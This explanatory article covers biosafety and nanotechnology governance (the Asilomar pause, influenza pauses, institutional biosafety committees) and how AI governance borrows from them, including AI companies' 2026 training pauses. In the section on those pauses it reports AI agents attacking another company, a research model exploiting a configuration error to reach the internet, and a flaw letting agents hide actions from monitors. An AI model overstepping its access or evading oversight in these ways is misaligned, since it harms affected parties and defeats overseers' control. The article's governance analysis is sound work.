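# Biosafety and nanotechnology governance and what AI governance has taken from them

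## Hazardous research and the rules made for it

Biosafety governance is the set of rules, committees and building standards that governments and research institutions use to try to keep work on microbes and toxins from harming the people who do it or anyone else. Nanotechnology governance covers materials engineered at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Biologists and officials have been adding to biosafety rules since the 1950s, while most nanotechnology rules date from after 2004. In both fields, people had to regulate hazards that nobody could yet measure. People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar difficulty, and they have borrowed terms, procedures and ideas for laws from both fields, especially biosafety.

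### Why research is hard to regulate

Much safety law starts from a product. When a company wants to sell a drug or a pesticide, a regulator can ask for tests of it. But research can do harm long before anyone has a product to sell. Resnik recounts in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024) that the SARS virus escaped twice from a laboratory in Beijing in 2003 and 2004, infecting nine people and killing one of them.

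Regulators also cannot look up how likely a harm is. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) defines a hazard as anything that can cause harm, and a risk as the combination of the harm's likelihood and severity. When biologists first joined DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, a technique they called recombinant DNA, they could list hazards but did not know how likely the harms were. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, the scientists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the technique expected their risk estimates to be intuitive at first and to improve with knowledge. They also agreed that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, which makes sense only if someone later corrects the estimates.

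Some guesses about the risks were much too high. Many people in the 1970s and 1980s feared that moving genes between species would create an "Andromeda Strain", the killer microbe of Michael Crichton's novel. In *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology*, Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues (2024) contrast that fear with the US National Academies' 2016 finding that genetically engineered foods on the market posed no higher risk to health than their conventional counterparts. But that finding is about foods, so it is little guide to the risk from dangerous pathogens in laboratories. In 1979 an accident at a laboratory in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, killed 66 people with anthrax. Soviet authorities hid the cause, and according to Resnik, outsiders could not verify it for 15 years.

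The people running the experiments are usually best placed to estimate the danger. In the summer of 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg told a summer school at Erice, in Sicily, about his plans to join DNA from two viruses. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes Berg's later recollection that about eighty people then stayed up until around midnight, drinking beer and arguing over the hazards of genetic engineering. Probably no government office could have started that conversation in 1971.

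Still, researchers who know a technique well may not know its dangers. Biochemists did most of the early recombinant DNA work, and *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that they had less experience of managing biological risks than microbiologists did. The problem persists, and WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) warns that many researchers may not recognise when someone could misuse their work. Researchers' careers and grants also depend on the experiment going ahead, so a government that relies on them gets the best available information from people with an interest in the answer.

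### The basic terms

Biosafety means the practices and facilities that prevent accidental exposure to harmful biological material or its accidental release, such as a sink where technicians wash their hands before leaving the laboratory. Biosecurity means the measures that prevent theft, misuse or deliberate release of harmful biological material or information, such as a lock on the freezer and an up-to-date inventory of its contents.

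Laboratory biosafety and biosecurity overlap a good deal in practice. A lock that keeps out a thief also keeps out an untrained student who might drop a vial, and WHO counts inventories, access restrictions and staff training as part of both. WHO also warns against confusing laboratory biosecurity with biosecurity in farming and environmental science, which includes keeping out invasive species.

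Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results or products someone could also use to cause harm. If a team works out why a vaccine fails against one strain of a virus, vaccine makers need that finding, but someone could also use it to make the vaccine fail. Much ordinary biology is dual-use in this broad sense, so from 2012 to 2026 US officials singled out a much smaller subset for extra review, called dual-use research of concern (DURC).

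Regulators define a nanomaterial as a material with particles or structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. Some sunscreens contain zinc oxide nanoparticles, which are so fine that the cream looks clear on the skin instead of white.

Hard law consists of rules that a government can enforce. Under the cosmetics regulation that the European Union (EU) passed in 2009, for example, a company that sells a sunscreen containing a nanomaterial there must declare the nanomaterial on the label. Soft law, as Marchant and colleagues define it, creates substantive expectations that a government cannot directly enforce. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, invites companies to submit safety data before they sell a genetically modified food. Companies may decline, but every company that has put such a food on the market has gone through this consultation.

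"Hard" rules are not necessarily more effective than "soft" ones. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists organised the Asilomar meeting of February 1975, and that a treaty between states, the Biological Weapons Convention, came into effect a month later. The treaty was legally binding, but the Soviet Union signed it and went on developing biological weapons in secret.

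### Biology: from accidents to attackers

The biosafety profession grew out of weapons research. The first meeting of what became the American Biosafety Association was held in 1955 at Fort Detrick, an army base in Maryland. Only military staff took part, and every session was classified. By 1966 universities, hospitals and private companies were also sending people.

Recombinant DNA made the hazards of research a concern for molecular biologists, and then for the public. In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, and the Asilomar conference followed seven months later. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA work. Institutions that took NIH money for this work had to set up an institutional biosafety committee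 (IBC), a local panel that reviews the experiments. By 1979 the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control had also settled on four grades of laboratory, called biosafety levels. In 1986, after companies had begun using the science to develop crops and medicines, the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided responsibility for the products among existing agencies.

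Nearly all of these rules dealt with accidents. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several journalists, killing five people and making 17 others ill. In 2008 the Federal Bureau of Investigation named its suspect as Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher at Fort Detrick who died before any trial. If the investigators were right, the attacker was a specialist authorised to work in the laboratory, and protective suits and filtered air do not stop such a person from misusing what is kept there.

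Congress responded in 2002 with two statutes on the possession, use and transfer of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on an official list. Resnik counted 68 in 2024. Published papers also came under suspicion, and several from the early 2000s, including a 2002 paper on recreating the poliovirus, led Congress to ask the National Research Council for advice. The council's 2004 report, *Biotechnology in the Age of Terrorism*, identified types of experiment that deserved special scrutiny, and the government set up a national advisory board on biosecurity the same year. A series of policies on dual-use research followed, the latest in July 2026.

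*Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* describes this history as one in which policymakers frequently reacted to a discovery or an attack, often slowly.

### Nanotechnology: from runaway machines to dust

The first widely known fear about nanotechnology was of self-copying machines that did not exist. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of molecules that could build copies of themselves, and considered what would happen if some escaped and kept copying. The result became popularly known as "grey goo". In January 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme. Three months later, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that scientists should give up research on self-replicating technologies altogether.

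Nobody has built Drexler's replicators. The US government has spent more than $43 billion on the programme, by the count of Marchant and colleagues, and it led to much more modest products, such as stain-resistant fabrics and stronger tennis rackets. Concern therefore shifted from self-replicating machines to particles that people might breathe in or swallow. In 2004 a report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering described how little anyone knew about the toxicity of such particles, and public debate grew sharply afterwards. Several campaign groups called for a moratorium on nanomaterials in cosmetics and food. Carbon nanotubes are long, thin and durable, which reminded toxicologists of asbestos, and a 2008 pilot study in mice reported asbestos-like effects.

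Officials acted earlier on nanotechnology than they had on biology. The International Organization for Standardization set up a technical committee on nanotechnologies in 2005, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, started a programme on the safety of nanomaterials in 2006. Both began while many nanotechnology products were still in development.

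Looking back after twenty years, Marchant and colleagues conclude that the risks were "overhyped" and the promises "oversold", and they find no evidence of a new wave of asbestos-like disease among workers who make nanomaterials. That finding is encouraging but not conclusive, because mesothelioma, the cancer most closely tied to asbestos, commonly appears several decades after exposure.

### What a government can do, and who escapes

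A government has roughly five ways to influence risky research, none of which covers everyone involved: conditions on funding, licences, product law, liability and persuasion.

Conditions on funding are the simplest rules to impose, because an agency can withhold a grant without asking a legislature for new powers. American biosafety relies largely on these conditions, but they don't bind institutions that receive no public money. Under its policy of July 2026, the United States Government (2026) can cut off funding for up to five years to an institution that breaks the rules. But it only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, and it acknowledges that reaching all of them would take further legislation.

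Licensing rules apply regardless of who funds the research. In the United States, only registered institutions and cleared people may hold a select agent, even if their funding is private. But a licensing system has to define what requires a licence, and a list of known pathogens can miss a new one. The rules also apply only within the country that makes them, and they miss anyone who never applies and isn't found by inspectors.

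Product law applies to sellers, so it does not cover research that ends without a product. It can also miss products that fit no existing category, which is why genetically engineered animals were hard to place in the American scheme. And it can exclude people unintentionally. Marchant and colleagues put the direct regulatory cost of approving one genetically modified product at more than $35 million, which most universities, unlike large companies, cannot afford.

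Under liability law, a court makes those who caused harm pay for it afterwards, but only if it can be shown who caused it. This can be difficult. COVID-19 has killed more than seven million people, and scientists still dispute whether the virus reached humans from an animal or through a laboratory accident. Even where the cause is clear, a small firm can do far more damage than it could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should.

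Persuasion includes guidance, codes of conduct, public criticism and pressure from colleagues and journals. It can reach people no statute covers, but it fails with anyone who does not hear it or does not care. Many journal editors are willing to check manuscripts for potential misuse, but WHO finds that they do so inconsistently.

Some people fall outside nearly all five. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes "grey zone" actors: hobbyists, under-resourced laboratories and newcomers with no biosafety staff, whose intentions are harmless or at worst unclear. Such an amateur may have no grant to lose, nothing to sell and little money to compensate a victim, and may never have seen a code of conduct. GovAI expects AI to increase the number of these actors by letting more people attempt advanced biological work.

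### What AI developers do

AI development has several stages that might need oversight. In training, a developer runs a program on thousands of specialised chips to process very large amounts of text and other data. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. In testing, staff and sometimes outside experts find out what the model can do, including things the developer does not want it to be able to do. Employees often start using the model for the company's own software and research before the public hears of it. The last stage is release, which takes two main forms. The company can keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, in which case it can monitor them or withdraw the service, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. The weights are a large but ordinary computer file, so a thief or a careless employee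 can copy them exactly without removing the original, and a developer that has published them cannot recall the copies.

Rules for biology and nanotechnology suit some of these stages better than others. A law that applies only when a product is sold would miss training, testing and internal use, much as product law misses laboratory research. Counting vials is an imperfect safeguard for pathogens, since a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more. Counting is even less useful for model weights, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

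### Names, procedures and legal powers

A proposal to run AI "like biosafety" can mean quite different things, and it helps to ask what would happen to a developer who refused to comply.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls its graded standards of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels. The borrowing may go no further than the name and the idea that precautions should increase in steps with the danger. It did not include an inspector or funding agency to enforce the standards, and a rival that ignores them faces no penalty.

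A borrowed procedure is a sequence of steps that people carry out in the new field much as they did in the old one. GovAI proposes two for work involving both AI and biology. Anyone who wanted access to an AI model with sufficiently dangerous biological abilities would first have to show a biosafety certificate, and laboratories would report accidents and near misses involving AI to a central registry, building on the existing reporting system for select agents. A company could immediately make the certificate a condition of its contracts, but a customer without one could try another company.

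When AI governance borrows a legal power, refusing to comply has legal consequences. An AI law modelled on the select-agent statutes might forbid anyone to hold the weights of certain models without registration, and let officials inspect and prosecute. Only a legislature can grant such a power, so a company cannot create it by copying a document. Marchant and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Congress had enacted no binding requirements on AI, while the EU had already passed its AI Act.

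American biosafety also relied on the government's power as a funder of research, which would be weak in AI. The NIH could make universities set up review committees in 1976 because it was paying for the research. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, pay for most of that work with private money.

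## Pauses on research

A pause on certain experiments is the quickest rule on research to start, because nobody has to write a safety standard or train inspectors first. But someone has to declare the pause and say which experiments it covers. A wide pause stops harmless work and loses the support of the people who have to observe it, while a narrow one lets a researcher do nearly the same experiment under another description. If the pause ends on a fixed date, everyone can wait for it to pass without making anything safer. Ending it on a condition, such as better evidence, means someone has to judge when the evidence is good enough, and the pause may last for years.

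Breaches of a pause are also hard to detect. Funders can read grant reports and inspectors can visit laboratories, but pauses have usually been voluntary and uninspected. Colleagues, journal editors and employees then have to notice a breach and speak up.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

The best-known pause came from scientists doing the research. Participants at a 1973 research conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards of recombinant DNA. Berg gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the following April, and in July eleven scientists published a letter in *Science* asking for a pause. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent the technique and were among those with the most to lose from a pause.

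The letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, so the signatories feared that new DNA might spread. The pause did not cover a third type of experiment, which joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but the signatories asked colleagues not to undertake it lightly. They admitted that they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

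The pause was to last until scientists had either better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who stopped work in July knew roughly when the pause would be discussed again.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. The claim is still plausible, because few laboratories could do the experiments, and academic biologists get little credit for unpublished work, while publishing would have revealed the breach.

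The meeting took place at Asilomar in February 1975, with 134 scientists according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, or 150 according to the National Library of Medicine. They had to decide whether to end the pause, but had very little new evidence about the hazards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) conceded that little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and even less about whether the added DNA would help them survive.

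So the participants relied on the other condition in the letter, ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers, and sorted experiments into four grades of risk, each with its own precautions. For the riskier grades, they wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. These bacteria were not ready yet, but the participants expected them soon and thought that using them could make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

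The participants still ruled out experiments with recombinant DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes, judging that no existing laboratory could handle either safely. They also ruled out growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. Individual scientists were to use the statement as a guide until national bodies wrote their own codes.

Berg and colleagues called the grades interim and expected to revise them up or down, and most went down. The NIH turned the Asilomar scheme into its guidelines of June 1976. A year later, specialists in gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also tested one of the feared combinations, a mouse tumour virus copied in bacteria, and reported in 1979 that it was far less infectious than the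 virus alone. The NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and again in 1980, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments. Loosening the rules took several years of work by people who knew about infection, and the Asilomar participants had recognised that molecular biologists usually did not.

### What the scientists left off the agenda

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants at the start of Asilomar that they would not discuss biological weapons or the ethics of altering human genes. Critics have objected ever since that the scientists picked the question they were best equipped to answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in May 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. Lawyers and journalists also attended, but the people who voted on the statement were overwhelmingly scientists who were waiting to do experiments.

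Berg and other defenders have replied that the participants had three and a half days to make an urgent decision. Gene therapy was years away, and if they had taken on every social question, they might have settled none, leaving the pause to collapse or continue without any rules.

This seems a fair answer about gene therapy, which later got its own reviews, but a weaker one about weapons. The Soviet Union was running a biological weapons programme at the time, and weakened bacteria and sealed cabinets don't protect against a state that makes dangerous organisms on purpose. It's hard to see what 150 biologists could have done about that in three days, but by leaving the subject out they helped make accidents the main concern of the rules that followed.

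### Two pauses on influenza research

The next well-known pause began in January 2012, after two teams had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. Thirty-nine influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a voluntary pause of 60 days. They would stop any work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and any experiments with the transmissible viruses they already had. They exempted studies of how easily natural strains spread, because health officials needed that information.

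The 60 days were supposed to give governments time to discuss the research. Governments took much longer, and the researchers held off for a year. In January 2013, forty influenza researchers declared the pause over but said scientists should keep waiting in any country that had not yet decided its rules. This condition covered scientists in the United States and in US-funded laboratories elsewhere. As in 1974, nobody checked whether scientists complied, but influenza was a small field and the signatories led many of its main laboratories.

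The US government imposed the next pause itself, in October 2014. After several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House announced that agencies would not fund new projects they could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (MERS is a coronavirus related to SARS.) Officials asked researchers with existing grants or private funding to stop voluntarily. Researchers could still test natural strains unless the tests were likely to enhance them, and an agency head could make an exception for work urgently needed for public health or national security.

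A funder is well placed to enforce a pause because it knows what it is paying for. But officials had to predict what an experiment would produce, and at first the pause covered too many projects. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and the agency had let ten of them resume. Five of those ten were on MERS, and researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice so they could test treatments.

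The funding pause lasted more than three years, during which the government commissioned a study of risks and benefits and took advice from its biosecurity board. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services issued a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them. In May 2025 the White House suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, again pending a new policy.

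### Calls to pause AI

AI researchers used the Asilomar name long before any of them paused research. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at the same site. Participants drew up 23 Asilomar AI Principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of those who voted. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The principles did not call for anyone to stop an experiment, so there was nothing to verify, and California's legislature could endorse them in 2018 without changing what any company did.

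In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The letter cited gain-of-function research as one of the technologies society had already paused. It called for a public, verifiable pause by all key developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies would not. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major developer announced a pause in response. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

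Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He thinks they could have taught researchers little about controlling models that could. He considers current models worth studying, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable objection to a pause with no plan for using the time, but six months could also have been spent writing rules, which is roughly what biologists did during their seven-month pause.

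By 2026 the preferred word was "pacing". The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and Amodei linked to it when he took up the phrase in September. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training, and he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first, which Amodei considers the key to checking any promise about pace. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also said pacing did not mean stopping, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

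### The AI companies' own pauses

OpenAI had already stopped some of its training by then. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, Hugging Face, and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. It covered only the latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and that much of the work on Astra had to wait for more secure computers, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. In *Path to Astra*, a September post, OpenAI said it had restarted the largest run on 28 August.

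OpenAI also adopted a rule for much smaller pauses. Help Net Security reports that if OpenAI's monitoring system raises an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The default is therefore to pause, but OpenAI runs the monitoring and its employees judge the alarms.

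The second pause was shorter and broader. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it repaired, and that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

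OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had reported on a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, in which they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

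On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and costly first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Smaller internal research continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, that more than 100 other employees were following, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

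Anthropic added a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety, alignment and security research, and it decides which projects qualify. The pause is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals.

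It is hard for outsiders to verify that a training run started late. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to other work anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic told prospective investors in October, before its shares went on sale, that it had delayed a new model by more than a month, and a false statement to them carries legal risk. The biologists of 1974 had no comparable check, but this one covers only the fact of the delay and does not show whether the safety work was good.

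METR might be able to do more, because an evaluator with an employee's access could look at the training schedule and see what the computers were doing. METR agreed in October to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices independently, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators have begun work. It is less clear whether METR could make Anthropic wait longer. Amodei says the company itself will judge in January whether it has done enough.

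Meanwhile, both companies kept selling new models. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released two on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. This was consistent with Anthropic's promise, since a delay in pretraining does not affect models that have already been pretrained, but it meant that customers saw little sign of a pause.

### Why 1975 is hard to repeat

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so a pause on AI might need fewer signatures than Berg's did, and the number of participants is probably not the obstacle. The bigger difference is how much each participant stands to lose. A biologist who stopped in 1974 risked being second to publish, and Berg and colleagues could still write that the technique had no practical application. There was some commercial interest, as Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during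 the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. By comparison, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial part of a lead.

Unlike AI companies, the biologists also had a common funder, the NIH, which made their informal agreement a condition of its grants within 16 months of Asilomar. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI complains that it paused in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. Rivals that tried to solve this by agreeing among themselves to slow down might break competition law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would therefore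 need government support, while Altman thinks that companies can start without it.

Cheating on a pause is also easier in AI than it was in biology. A company can train a model and use it internally for months without telling anyone, while biologists had to publish to benefit from an experiment.

Amodei proposes legislation and rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees. Writing for the group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international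 slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed. Both positions depend on how long it would take to make very capable AI safe, which nobody has a good way to measure.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a proposal closer to the 1974 letter. All developers would promise not to cross certain limits until they could monitor their models better. Like Berg, he would end the restriction when a safeguard is in place rather than on a set date. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). However, companies' scores would be hard to compare because models process text in fragments called tokens, and companies divide text differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's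 do. This lowers their perplexity per token, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it was.

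## Committees that approve experiments before they start

After the biologists at Asilomar ended their pause, the NIH gave institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) many of the decisions, from 1976, about which experiments could go ahead and under what conditions. A committee reads a researcher's plan, checks the researcher's estimate of the risk and decides whether the experiment may start. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) counted 1,362 IBCs on the NIH's register.

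### One experiment under review

Suppose a biologist wants to add a gene for a glowing protein to dengue virus so she can track the virus in infected mice. Her university receives NIH money for genetic engineering, so it has to follow the NIH Guidelines. Before she starts, she must send the committee a signed registration document that lists where the DNA comes from, what the inserted sequence is, which organism or virus will carry it, any foreign protein she wants to produce, and what containment she will use.

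She also has to classify the experiment under Section III of the Guidelines, which has six categories.

| Category | What must happen before work starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | The NIH director and the committee approve, after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it |
| III-B | The NIH's Office of Science Policy sets the containment and the committee approves | Work with genes for extremely potent toxins |
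| III-C | The committee at the trial site approves, as do any other regulators involved | Putting engineered genetic material into human volunteers |
| III-D | The committee approves | Adding genes to a microbe that causes human disease |
| III-E | Nothing, but the researcher notifies the committee on starting | Creating engineered mice that need only the lowest containment |
| III-F | Nothing, because the work is exempt | Buying engineered mice |

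The III-A rule covers one of the experiments that Berg's 1974 letter asked scientists to put off. If an experiment fits more than one category, the rules for III-A, III-B and III-C take priority. An experiment that fits III-F as well as III-D or III-E is exempt. Institutions can be stricter. The University of Mississippi, for example, requires committee approval even for exempt experiments.

Dengue virus causes human disease, so the biologist's experiment falls under III-D. She next estimates the risk, starting from four risk groups that rank microbes by how badly they affect a healthy adult and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. Microbes in group 1 don't make healthy adults ill, while those in group 4 are likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually cannot treat. Dengue virus is in group 2. She then considers factors such as how much virus she will grow, how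 it spreads, and whether the added gene could change its behaviour. The Guidelines describe risk assessment as "ultimately a subjective process", which is a good reason to have someone else check hers.

The containment required depends on the experiment as well as the risk group. Laboratories can grow dengue virus at the second of the four biosafety levels, but the Guidelines recommend stricter containment when researchers infect animals with it. The committee might therefore let a researcher grow the virus in one room and require her to infect mice in another. It can always ask for more precautions than the Guidelines specify, but it generally needs the NIH's permission to accept fewer. Ohio State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) e-Protocol Guidance* tells researchers that they don't have to convince the committee that their work carries no risk.

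After the committee approves the experiment, the biologist has to submit an amendment if she wants to make a change that affects the risk. The Guidelines do not specify how long an approval lasts, so committees decide for themselves. In February 2026, the committee at the VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System, which serves military veterans, discussed this (*IBC Minutes*, 2026). Some members thought it was pointless to reread every application each year, because little usually changed and researchers filed amendments when something did. But one concern was that the committee might lose track of high-risk studies. The members settled on three years for most projects and one year for those that need dual-use screening.

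### Members, outsiders and the penalty

Under the current rules, as Jordan summarises them, a committee needs at least five members who between them understand genetic engineering. At least two must have no other connection with the institution. They represent the surrounding community, which would bear some of the harm if a microbe escaped. The committee must also include the institution's biosafety officer, who inspects laboratories and advises researchers, if the institution works at either of the two highest biosafety levels or grows engineered organisms in large volumes.

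The University of Washington's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2022) record that eight members attended a meeting in July, most of them scientists or safety staff at the university. Two were community members, one of whom worked for the local public health department. A health official can follow a technical discussion better than most residents, but is less likely to ask what a worried neighbour would.

Members may not vote on their own projects. At another meeting the same year, the University of Washington committee's chair reminded members that sharing a grant with the applicant or being related to them also counts as a conflict of interest. These rules do not address a bigger conflict, which is that most members work for the institution that will receive the grant, and the person whose experiment they delay this month may review theirs next year. Two outsiders on a committee of five can also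 lose every vote. The NIH accepts this arrangement partly because local people know things that a federal reviewer would not, such as whether a laboratory's ventilation keeps breaking down.

The NIH's main threat against a project that breaks the Guidelines is to suspend, limit or end funding for that project and for all other genetic engineering research at the institution. It can also require the institution to get NIH approval before starting some or all such projects. These penalties apply even if a company or charity paid for the experiment, as long as the institution receives NIH money for similar work. Anyone can report a breach. An agency will probably hesitate to stop a whole university's research over missing paperwork, so the milder penalty of requiring prior approval may be more credible.

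A hobbyist, or a company that takes no NIH money for genetic engineering, can usually ignore the Guidelines. The Guidelines cover only engineered or synthetic genetic material, so they do not require a researcher to get the committee's approval to grow a dangerous natural bacterium without altering its genes. The rules on select agents cover some of this work, and many institutions voluntarily have their committees review more of it, but some still gets no review.

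### The evidence on how committees perform

In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond faxed 390 committees to ask for their minutes. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) notes that few people had heard of the committees at the time. The Guidelines already required institutions to give minutes to anyone who asked, so Hammond was testing both whether they followed that rule and how carefully they reviewed experiments. His group, the Sunshine Project, published its findings as *Mandate for Failure*.

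Hammond was a campaigner, but some scientists shared his concern. *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities*, the campaign group GMWatch's copy of a 2005 article about the survey, quotes Mark Wheelis, a biological weapons expert at the University of California at Davis. The government was then considering giving the committees a role in biosecurity. Wheelis said they would first have to become a critical, authoritative review board instead of "a rubber stamp".

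Minutes are limited evidence of how carefully a committee works, because the quality of its records may not match the quality of its review. They are also of little use in judging whether review prevents accidents. That would require comparing accident rates at similar laboratories with strict and lax committees, using reliable accident figures. But when minutes are missing or thin, outsiders have no way to check a committee's work.

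In March 2025, the NIH told institutions to post the approved minutes of every committee meeting from that June onwards, so the public no longer has to ask for them, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Institutions may still black out sensitive passages. Rebecca Moritz, the biosafety director at Colorado State University, says in Salon's *The worrying murkiness of institutional biosafety committees* (a reprint of the Undark investigation) that she supports openness as long as it does not endanger security, researchers' personal safety or intellectual property. She adds that some other institutions are much more reluctant to talk about their work.

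Published minutes are only useful if people read them closely. The Los Angeles committee's minutes record its vote on three-year approvals as nine in favour and ten abstentions, although only nine voting members were present. This is presumably a typing error, but it stayed on a public website.

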